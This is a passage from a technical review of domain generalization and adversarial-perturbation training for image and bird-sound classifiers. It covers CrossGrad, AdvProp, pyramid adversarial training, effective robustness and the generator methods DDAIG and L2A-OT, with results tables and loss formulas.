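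Larger steps could move the images further from the source style, but the images may then no longer match their labels. In a 28-by-28 image of a 7, erasing the top bar might turn 20 white pixels black, a Euclidean change of only 4.5, and leave something very like a 1. Swapping black and white across the whole image is a change of 28, yet the digit is still a 7. Any limit on size that allows this harmless change therefore also allows the harmful one.

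The label gradient makes this worse because it points towards other classes. If the classifier has learned anything sensible about digits, a long enough step in that direction starts to turn the image into another digit. CrossGrad's domain gradient is safer in principle, but large steps are still unsafe because its domain features may retain traces of the label.

Changes of shape are harder still. A rotation can be written as the original image plus a difference, but that difference has to erase the old strokes and draw new ones. If 100 white pixels move to new positions, 200 values change by 1, which is a distance of 14.1. A limit of 8/255 on all 784 values allows a distance of at most 0.88. Small additive steps can't produce the rotation gradually either, because adding half of the difference gives two faint overlapping digits rather than one digit turned halfway. This is probably why CrossGrad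 did badly when Zhou and colleagues trained it on sources with no rotated images and tested it on rotated digits. Its accuracy at 50 degrees was only 30.1%.

### Filling gaps between known domains

Shankar and colleagues report two experiments that help show what CrossGrad's altered data can replace. In one, they used recordings of spoken commands instead of images and treated each speaker as a domain. They varied the number of training speakers and always tested on the same new speakers. The table gives the accuracy of plain training in per cent and each method's gain or loss in percentage points.

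| Training speakers | Plain training | Label gradient | CrossGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.2 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| 100 | 72.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| 200 | 79.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | 88.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

CrossGrad helps less as the number of real speakers grows, and its small loss at 1,000 speakers is not statistically significant. Adding real speakers also helped far more than altering recordings. Going from 40 to 100 speakers raised accuracy without CrossGrad by 10.4 points, while CrossGrad added 2.3 points, about as much as 13 extra speakers would add on a straight-line estimate.

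This pattern is consistent with, but not strong evidence for, the view that CrossGrad fills gaps between the domains it already has and cannot reach new ones. The label gradient uses no information about speakers, yet its benefit shrinks in the same way. Most regularisers help less as data accumulate, whatever kind of variation they add.

The other experiment is more informative. It used MNIST digits rotated by six angles, five for training and the sixth for testing. Accuracy is in per cent.

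| Test angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label gradient | 89.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| CrossGrad | 88.3 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 91.4 |

When the test angle lay between training angles, CrossGrad matched or beat all four methods in the comparison. At 0 and 75 degrees, outside the training range, it fell behind the label gradient by 1.4 and 0.7 points. These margins are small, but the change in ranking is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because both methods lose accuracy at those angles, which only shows that the angles are harder.

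Shankar and colleagues explain that the domain gradient does not point outside the training domains, which is plausible given the form of the loss. If a classifier knows the angles from 15 to 75 degrees, raising its loss on a digit at 15 degrees requires shifting probability to the other known angles, which are all larger. The step therefore tends to lead back into the known range, even though the test digits are at 0 degrees. The same problem arises with a new style outside the range of the sources.

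### What pictures and plots can show

The visual evidence comes from two papers that propose rival methods. One provides the salt-and-pepper comparison. The other, *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, shows sample images in which CrossGrad's output differs only subtly from the originals, while the paper's own generator visibly changes colours and contrast. These pictures are good evidence that CrossGrad does not produce a new style, but weaker evidence that its images are useless for training, since CrossGrad still raised average accuracy on Digits-DG from 73.7% to 75.8%. The paper acknowledges that its own synthetic domains do not look drastically different from one another, and argues that differences which seem slight to a person can matter to a network. If that is right, CrossGrad's subtle changes could matter too.

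*Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* also compares the methods with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. In these plots, CrossGrad's images largely overlap the source domains, whereas the generator's images form separate clusters between them. The overlap is consistent with the pictures, but there are several reasons not to conclude much more from it.

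Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, the width of a gap in the plot is a poor measure of the size of a shift. The generator is also trained explicitly to maximise the distance between its images and the sources in a domain classifier's features, and the plots show domain features too, so clear separation mostly confirms that the training worked. It does not show that the new images will be useful to a classifier, since images of static would probably also land far from every source. Showing that would require plotting real target domains as well and checking whether the synthetic images lie closer to them than the source images do.

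The two groups also had different goals. Shankar and colleagues counted it as a success when altered digits landed among those at neighbouring angles, because such digits can stand in for angles missing from the training set. Overlap with neighbouring domains is a fault only if the goal is to leave the region that the sources cover. It may be what is needed when the new domain is a font between two known ones, but it is not when the new domain is sketches and the sources contain none.

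### The frequency account

Other researchers have studied which kinds of detail the perturbations change. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail such as fur or grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used this description to explain why training on perturbed images helps with some changes and hurts with others.

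They compared plain training with training on random noise and with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photos that a program has damaged in 15 ways at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the levels.

| Test images | Plain training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
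|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Both kinds of perturbation helped greatly against noise, which has more high-frequency content than natural images do. Both hurt performance on fog and contrast changes, which mainly alter low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes damage.

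The evidence is clearest for random noise augmentation, which lowered accuracy by 25 points on contrast changes but by less than three on undamaged photos. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by nine points on undamaged photos, so its 17-point loss on fog is only partly due to fog, and its five-point loss on contrast is smaller than its loss on undamaged photos. But Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the set-up.

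More direct tests support the explanation. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength. The plainly trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the plain network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

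Training on low-frequency noise did not fix the problem, which suggests that frequency is not its only cause. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest, although the network became more resistant to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that natural images carry so much of their content in low frequencies that a network cannot easily learn to ignore them. The result also bears on the earlier point about pixels changing together, because the noise had fog's mix of frequencies but its waves combined at random instead of forming an even haze.

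A varied set of ordinary transformations did better. AutoAugment, a policy that applies a learned mixture of image edits, reached 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits. However, all these tests use artificial damage, so they do not show how the networks would perform on images from a new hospital or city.

### What later work changed

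Later research has confirmed part of the frequency account and corrected another part. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in an adversarial perturbation most affect a network's output. For networks with standard training, high frequencies mattered most on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies did on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. Dependence on low frequencies also varied between datasets. Removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency range from the training images reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

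"Salt-and-pepper noise" is therefore not a fair description of adversarial perturbations in general. But this is little reason to treat them as imitations of style. Maiya and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets can be invisible to people, so even a smooth perturbation can look nothing like a new palette.

Maiya and colleagues also dispute a claim they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no protection against them. In Maiya and colleagues' own experiments, such training worked well. The two sets of results are compatible, because the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise did resist low-frequency waves better, although it handled fog itself worse.

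The network matters as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a network biased towards low frequencies yields perturbations that are more concentrated at those frequencies. This is fairly direct evidence that the perturbations reflect the classifier's biases, and it suggests that they could change during training. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for an adversarially trained network had a mix of frequencies close to that of natural images. The later rounds of Volpi and colleagues' method attack a network already trained on altered images, so they might produce less noise-like changes than the first round, though Volpi and colleagues did not test this.

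Researchers still disagree about which frequencies the perturbations occupy. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports that they lie mostly in the higher-frequency parts of the low-frequency bands, consistently across three datasets, four networks and two attacks. This seems to conflict with Maiya and colleagues' finding that the pattern depends strongly on the dataset, but the two studies use different measures. The 2024 study compares altered and original images within each band, so a perturbation counts for more where the image itself has little content. It also could not completely separate the perturbations from the images by frequency.

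Later work better supports the effect on training. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) still treats a bias towards low frequencies as a built-in weakness of ordinary adversarial training. It adds a module to the network that adjusts vulnerable high-frequency features instead of letting training suppress them. In tests on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the modified network made more use of fine detail while still capturing broad patterns. The module changes how the network uses its images without changing their style.

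## Does training on pixel perturbations help with natural shifts anyway?

Training on perturbed photos may help a classifier handle real changes it hasn't seen, such as sketches or scans from another hospital, even though perturbed photos don't look like either. This could happen if the training teaches the classifier to rely less on fragile detail. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early test of this idea. It evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. By the paper's count, 78 were standard models, 86 had an intervention meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 were trained on far more data (which leaves ten unaccounted for).

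Seven of the tests used natural shifts, with only unedited images. ImageNetV2 contains new photos collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, supplied two tests each. ImageNet-A consists of photos that ResNet-50, an ordinary network, got wrong. The other tests used images edited with noise, blur, simulated weather, transferred styles or adversarial perturbations.

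### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other photos too. Among the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A method that raises both may therefore have produced a better ImageNet classifier without making it any more robust. Taori and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness:

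ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy under the shift expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. β comes from a straight line fitted through the standard models after each accuracy p is converted to log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

Suppose the fitted line predicts that the shift cuts the odds of a correct answer by 40%. A standard model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2.4 to 1, or 70.6% accuracy. A standard model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 5.4 to 1, or 84.4%. In the paper's example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. A's effective robustness is 75 − 70.6 = 4.4 points and B's is 76 − 84.4 = −8.4 points, although B is slightly more accurate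 on the shifted images.

Effective robustness can be positive even for a method that makes a model less accurate. The paper therefore adds relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy under shift minus the original model's. If A had been made by adversarially training a standard model that scored 90% without the shift and 84.4% with it, A's relative robustness would be 75 − 84.4 = −9.4 points. The deployment gap would have shrunk from 5.6 points to 5, but the original model would still be more accurate both with and without the shift.

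### How adversarially trained models fared

Results on video were similar. In the harder video test, a model fails if it misclassifies any of up to 20 frames that look much like the chosen frame. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. For the versions built on ResNet-50, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9, but relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7. These versions lost less accuracy than their low standard accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary ResNet-50 usually still did better.

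Even effective robustness was small on new collections of photos. One ResNet-50, trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value, had an effective robustness of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNet accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained without perturbations.

Taori and colleagues also asked whether robustness to edited images predicts robustness to natural shift. The table gives the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness across the non-standard models, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no predictive value.

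| Natural shift | Noise, blur and similar edits | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

They conclude that robustness to edited images is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. That is fair for the first three rows but too sweeping for video. The high correlations in the last two rows make sense, because searching for the worst of several near-identical frames is much like an adversarial attack in which the camera supplies the perturbations. Correlation doesn't guarantee that training on an edit will help. Robustness to brightness changes was among the better predictors for new photo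 collections, yet a model trained on such changes gained no substantial effective robustness there.

More recent work also finds that resistance to attack and robustness to natural shifts diverge. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models while adapting a pretrained network to new tasks. On the photo collection Caltech256, resistance to attack peaked at about 25% early on and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached roughly 90%. On DomainNet, which has six domains, accuracy on unseen domains closely tracked accuracy on the training domain rather than resistance to attack. They did not train on perturbed images, but their result is a reason not to choose a model for a new domain by its resistance to attack.

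### More data, and an exception for artworks

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that Taori and colleagues found to help on several natural shifts. The gains were small on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. The most accurate model used 300 million extra images, and its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

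Quantity alone doesn't explain the benefit. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of −0.23. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size or removing classes lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Diversity is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments did not vary diversity separately from the source of the data.

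Changes in style are an important exception to the poor record of adversarial training. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. An adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and relative robustness of 5.7, so it was also more accurate than its plainly trained counterpart. Several adversarially trained models also did well on a collection of sketches. Some models trained on web-scale data did even better, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though their training data may have included artworks.

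This is surprising, because perturbed photos contain nothing like a painting. The frequency account in the previous section suggests a likely reason, since a painted dog has the wrong texture but roughly the right outline. Some of the 22.7 points may come from the denoising layers rather than the perturbations. Still, the result weakens the argument that augmented images must show a new style to prepare a classifier for one.

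### AdvProp: keeping ordinary accuracy

The main obstacle in these results is the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, measured this loss on EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network. ImageNet accuracy was 81.7% with plain training and 78.2% with training only on adversarial images. They suspected that adversarial and ordinary images come from different distributions and that a network learns badly when it treats them as one.

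Their remedy, AdvProp, uses separate batch normalisation for ordinary and adversarial images. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Suppose a feature averages 0 on ordinary images and 2 on adversarial ones. Normalising an equal mixture subtracts 1 from every value, so the ordinary images average −1 and the adversarial ones +1. Normalising each kind separately centres both at 0.

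For each batch, AdvProp makes adversarial copies by taking up to five small gradient steps through the adversarial normalisation, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. It then computes the loss on both sets of images, using a separate normalisation for each but the same weights otherwise, and minimises the sum. At test time the network uses only the ordinary normalisation, so prediction takes no extra computation.

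AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 for larger ones. The table gives scores on harder tests, first for ordinary training and then for AdvProp, both with the AutoAugment augmentation policy. ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged photos and is scored by error, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
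|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (smallest) | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 13.1 → 14.6 |
| B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 |
| B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| B7 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 |

Only ImageNet-A is a natural shift, and its seven-point gain for B7 is less impressive than it looks. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. B7 gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, so one would expect a gain of about 5.6 from that alone. (This is rough, because they measured ImageNet accuracy on the 200 classes that the two sets share.)

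Their tests of the released AdvProp models show the same contrast between edited and natural images. For B7, AdvProp raised average accuracy on damaged photos from 62.8% to 68.9%, while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose from 0.32 to 0.66 points. But on ImageNet-R, an AdvProp model reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, with effective robustness of 7.5 points. So AdvProp seems to keep some of the benefit for artworks without the usual loss of accuracy.

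With five attack steps, AdvProp needs about seven forward and seven backward passes per batch, instead of one of each. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which tries to reduce this computation, reports that AdvProp loses a lot of accuracy when it is limited to the computation used in ordinary training.

### Pyramid perturbations: changing pixels together

AdvProp isn't directly applicable to vision transformers, a newer kind of network that usually has no batch normalisation. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the perturbation instead. As *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) writes it, the total change is

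δ = Σₛ mₛ · C(δₛ),

where δₛ is a pattern in which every tile of s by s pixels shares one value, C clips the pattern to the permitted size, and mₛ is a multiplier that is larger for coarser tiles. Images can usually bear larger changes at coarse scales without changing class. With a limit of 4/255 and a multiplier of 10, for example, a coarse tile could become brighter by 0.16, close to the change of exposure that lay far out of reach for the ordinary perturbations in the previous section.

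The method partly answers the objection that gradient steps treat every pixel separately, because it can produce patches of light, shade or colour. However, its square tiles are still very different from brush strokes. Herrmann and colleagues pair it with "matched" dropout, which switches off the same parts of the network for an image and its perturbed copy.

"Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance" reports that a transformer trained on ImageNet alone gained 1.82 points on the standard test and between 1.76 and 15.68 points on seven measures of robustness. It reached 53.9% on ImageNet-R and 41.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. The AdvProp model scored higher on ImageNet-R, at 57.8%, but the underlying networks differ, so this doesn't rank the two methods. Better standard accuracy may account for part of the robustness gains. A gain of 15.68 points is too large to dismiss for that reason,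 although several of the seven measures use edited images rather than natural shifts.

### Bird recordings from the field

One of the best tests on data from actual use involves bird recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify birds from spectrograms, which show the strength of each pitch over time and can be processed like images. The training recordings mostly feature one bird, recorded clearly, while the test recordings come from unattended field microphones, with varying equipment, background noise and several species calling at once.

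They perturb each spectrogram with a single gradient step of up to 0.1 per value, after standardising the data. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f(x + δ), f(x)).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network for changing its answer when the perturbation δ is added, so the target for the altered input is the network's own prediction rather than the label. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training also perturbs the network's weights.

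They tested two networks, the ordinary ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, which compares inputs with learned examples of each species. The table gives class mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the network ranks recordings of each species, averaged over species. Each code stands for a field collection.

| Field collection | ConvNeXt, plain → adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, plain → adversarial |
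|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| SSW | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| NES | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| SNE | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| HSN | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| UHH | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

These are gains in performance under a natural shift, so they count as relative robustness in the sense above. A variant that perturbs the network's internal features instead of its predictions helped less, with means of 0.39 and 0.41.

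Heinrich and colleagues report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the feature variant and 0.43 for the better-performing variant. Neither is statistically significant at the usual level, which requires about 0.79 with seven collections, so the trend is weak evidence at most.

The comparison turns the input and weight perturbations on or off together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The perturbation size of 0.1 also came from tests on an eighth collection, which has its own field recordings. That is reasonable practice, but a developer without field recordings could not have done it. The gains were larger on that eighth collection, from 0.47 to 0.56 for ConvNeXt.

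### When perturbations favour the wrong cue

Adversarial training can also do harm by making a classifier rely more on a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds photo collection, for example, water birds mostly appear against water, so a network may learn the background instead of the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can strengthen such shortcuts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out when it strengthens them and when it weakens them.

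The analysis assumes two classes and two features with Gaussian noise. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a proportion ζ of the training data and in half of the test data. A linear classifier learns from clean data, its gradients determine the perturbations, and a second classifier learns from the perturbed data. This two-stage scheme stands in for adversarial training, which is harder to analyse because the perturbations change at every step.

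In a simplified calculation, a perturbation that may change each feature by at most ε moves both features by the full ε against the label. The core feature's average signal falls from μ₁ to μ₁ − ε. The spurious feature sometimes points the wrong way, so its average signal starts at only (2ζ − 1)μ₂, and it also falls by ε. The second classifier relies less on the feature that loses the larger share of its signal. The table uses ε = 0.2.

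| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 10% | 22% |

The perturbation makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut in the top row, where the shortcut is both easy to learn and nearly always right in training, and less in the other two rows. Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in their full analysis. If the limit applies to the total length of the perturbation instead, each feature moves in proportion to its weight, so both features lose similar shares and the benefit largely disappears.

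Their experiments, including some with ordinary adversarial training, agree with the theory but use only artificial data with two features. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure how easily a network can separate each feature in real images. The analysis explains how the same training could help in one dataset and hurt in another, but developers can't yet use it to determine which case applies.

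### Conditions that separate help from harm

The performance lost through adversarial training depends most on the size of the perturbation. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plainly and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unedited ImageNet validation photos. The table shows the ResNet-50 results as percentages of all photos, with the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation.

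| Limit in training | Only the adversarially trained network is right | Only the plain network is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 16.9 |

Raising the perturbation limit from 0.5 to 3 more than doubled the losses and slightly reduced the gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to photos in which fine detail misleads the plain network. Removing high frequencies let that network classify 31.8% of these photos correctly. Any two networks disagree on some photos, so some cases in the middle column may not be due to adversarial training. Under a natural shift, the gains could exceed the losses if fine detail misleads the plain network more often in the target domain than in the source. This would happen most easily with small perturbations.

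But small perturbations are not always best. Pyramid training allows large changes at coarse scales, and ConvNeXt's best result on the eighth bird collection came at 0.1, in the middle of the range tested. A safer rule is that large changes need structure that protects the label, and that the network must keep learning from ordinary images. AdvProp, pyramid training and the bird-sound method all keep ordinary images in training, whereas training only on adversarial images lowered B3's score by 3.5 points.

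The kind of shift explains much of the remaining disagreement. Training on perturbations has helped with background noise in field recordings, and with artworks that change texture but keep outlines. It has done little for new photo collections such as ImageNetV2, where the style hardly changes and something else seems to cause the difficulty. For a new hospital or camera, it may help if the change mainly disturbs fine detail. A noisier scanner might fit that description better than a different stain, but none of these studies tested either.

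These methods seem to help more when training data is scarce relative to the size of the network. AdvProp helped larger networks more on the same training set, which suggests it works partly by preventing overfitting. Xie and colleagues note that earlier gains from fully supervised adversarial training appeared only on small datasets such as MNIST, and CrossGrad's benefit disappeared as the number of real speakers grew. A developer who can collect data from more sites should probably do that first, because perturbations can train a network to ignore a cue but provide no information about what data from another site looks like.

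## How do generator networks synthesise domains outside the sources?

One can train a network to alter images instead of computing a new gradient step for each one. The same weights must then work for the whole training set, and the changes can be large enough to see. Zhou and three colleagues took this approach in their 2020 method, DDAIG (Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation). That same year, their paper *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* introduced a second method, L2A-OT (Learning to Augment by Optimal Transport). Both methods need several source domains and a record of which domain each image came from.

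### DDAIG's three networks

DDAIG consists of a label classifier f, a domain classifier h and a transformation network T. The two classifiers share an architecture, and T produces a change to add to the image rather than a finished picture:

x̃ = x + λ · T(x).

The last layer of T keeps its output between −1 and 1, so λ is the most that any pixel value can change. Zhou and colleagues typically set it between 0.1 and 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 allows changes about three times as large as the 8/255 limit common in adversarial attacks, and λ = 0.7 allows changes about 22 times as large.

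Unlike gradient steps, T has a branch that averages its internal features across all positions and feeds the average back to each one, so the change at one pixel can depend on the whole image. This makes it easier for T to tint an entire background consistently. In one elephant photo, T added green and pink to the background and strengthened the skin texture.

T learns by minimising

J_L(f(x̃), y) − J_D(h(x̃), d),

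where J_L is the label loss, J_D is the domain loss, y is the class and d is the source domain. This is low when f still predicts the right class and h no longer identifies the source. The label classifier minimises

(1 − α) · J_L(f(x), y) + α · J_L(f(x̃), y),

with α fixed at 0.5, so original and altered images count equally. The domain classifier minimises J_D(h(x), d) on original images only. Each training step goes as follows.

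1. Draw a batch of source images, alter them with T, and update T.
2. Alter the same batch again with the updated T, and train f on both versions.
3. Train h on the originals.

During a warm-up period, the label classifier f trains only on the original images while the transformation network T is already learning. This keeps f from training on T's output when T has barely begun to train. On PACS, the warm-up lasts for the first three of 25 passes through the data.

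The loss for T only partly protects the label, because T can in principle offset damage to the label by hiding the source domain better. Both terms of the loss are negative logarithms of a probability, so if f assigns probability p_y to the correct class and h assigns probability p_d to the true source, the loss equals log(p_d/p_y). Suppose both probabilities are 0.9 for an unaltered image, which makes the ratio 1. A change that cuts p_d to 0.09 and leaves p_y alone lowers the ratio to 0.1. A change that cuts p_d to 0.01 and p_y to 0.1 gives the same ratio, and therefore the same loss, although f would now probably pick another class.

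Training f on the altered images should raise p_y again, since f learns to recognise them. But f and T are both trained to lower the label loss, so T could add a particular tint to every 7, and f could learn to classify by the tint instead of the digit. CrossGrad instead protects its labels by training the domain classifier to ignore changes that affect the label, a step that DDAIG omits.

### Where the domain loss pushes an image

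With three sources, an image from one could fool the domain classifier by coming to resemble another. Zhou and colleagues argue that their domain loss prevents this, because maximising it lowers the score for the image's own domain while giving "equal gradients" to the scores for the other two, so neither dominates.

The gradients for the other source domains are equal only when the classifier gives those domains equal probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that, for this type of loss, the derivative with respect to each logit (the raw score before conversion into probabilities) is the category's predicted probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. Suppose the logits for three domains are 2, 1 and 0, and the first domain is correct. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so maximising the loss pushes the second logit up by 0.245 and the third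 by only 0.090. The image therefore moves mainly towards whichever of the other sources it already resembles more.

The imbalance also grows. The table shows the probabilities after repeated steps of size 1 along the gradient, applied directly to the logits.

| Steps | Own domain | Nearer source | Farther source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.521 | 0.129 |
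| 3 | 0.152 | 0.727 | 0.122 |

After three steps the classifier would assign the image to the nearer source with 73% probability. Real training is less direct, because it adjusts the weights of T for many images at once and also has to keep the label loss low. Still, the loss doesn't penalise this outcome, because it depends only on the probability of the image's own domain. An image assigned to the second source with 98% probability has the same loss as one split evenly between the second and third.

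One could instead train T towards an even split between the other domains. With the same logits, the upward pushes would be 0.255 and 0.410, with the larger push going to the farther source until the two are level. This still would not guarantee a new domain, because a blend of two sources could also produce an even split.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In a t-SNE plot for PACS, the transformed images lie apart from all the sources, which suggests that they did not simply move into a neighbouring domain, although such plots are weak evidence. A more direct check would be to count how often the domain classifier assigns transformed images to another source, but the paper doesn't report this. A pull towards the nearer source could still be useful, because images between two known domains can help with a target that also lies between them.

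### Adding geometry

Adding values to pixels is a poor way to rotate an image, so Zhou and colleagues also tried putting a spatial transformer in front of T. This small network chooses a geometric transformation, such as a rotation, and resamples the image. T then adds its perturbation to the resampled image. The table gives the percentage accuracy at all five angles of the rotated-digit test.

| Method | 0° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° |
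|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGrad | 96.7 | 82.7 | 65.1 | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| DDAIG, perturbation only | 96.6 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 54.1 | 40.3 |
| DDAIG with spatial transformer | 96.4 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 61.1 | 46.6 |

The spatial transformer made no difference at 20 degrees, added 4.6 to 7 points of accuracy at the larger angles, and lowered accuracy on upright digits by 0.2 points. The source domains did not differ in rotation, so nothing in the data suggested it as a likely shift. The generator may have produced rotations because a domain classifier trained only on upright digits is less certain about tilted ones. The useful knowledge came from the designers' decision to allow geometric changes.

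The plain perturbation's advantage over CrossGrad, which reached 10.2 points at 50 degrees, is more surprising. Zhou and colleagues conclude that T had learned changes more sophisticated than changes of style. That is possible, but a classifier that depends less on colour and background might also cope better with tilted strokes. The test did not include plain training, so the gain from either method is unknown.

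### L2A-OT: distance in place of a wrong guess

L2A-OT trains its generator to move whole batches of images away from the source, instead of rewarding it for each image that the domain classifier gets wrong. The generator takes an image and a code for one of several new domains, and outputs a complete new image. Its architecture comes from StarGAN, a network that translates images between known domains. By default there are as many new domains as sources, and each training step pairs every source with a different new domain.

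Write X_k for a batch from source k and G(X_k, k̃) for its version in new domain k̃. The generator maximises two quantities:

novelty = d(G(X_k, k̃), X_k),

diversity = d(G(X_j, j̃), G(X_k, k̃)), for different new domains j̃ and k̃.

Novelty moves the generated images away from their source, and diversity keeps the new domains from all turning out the same.

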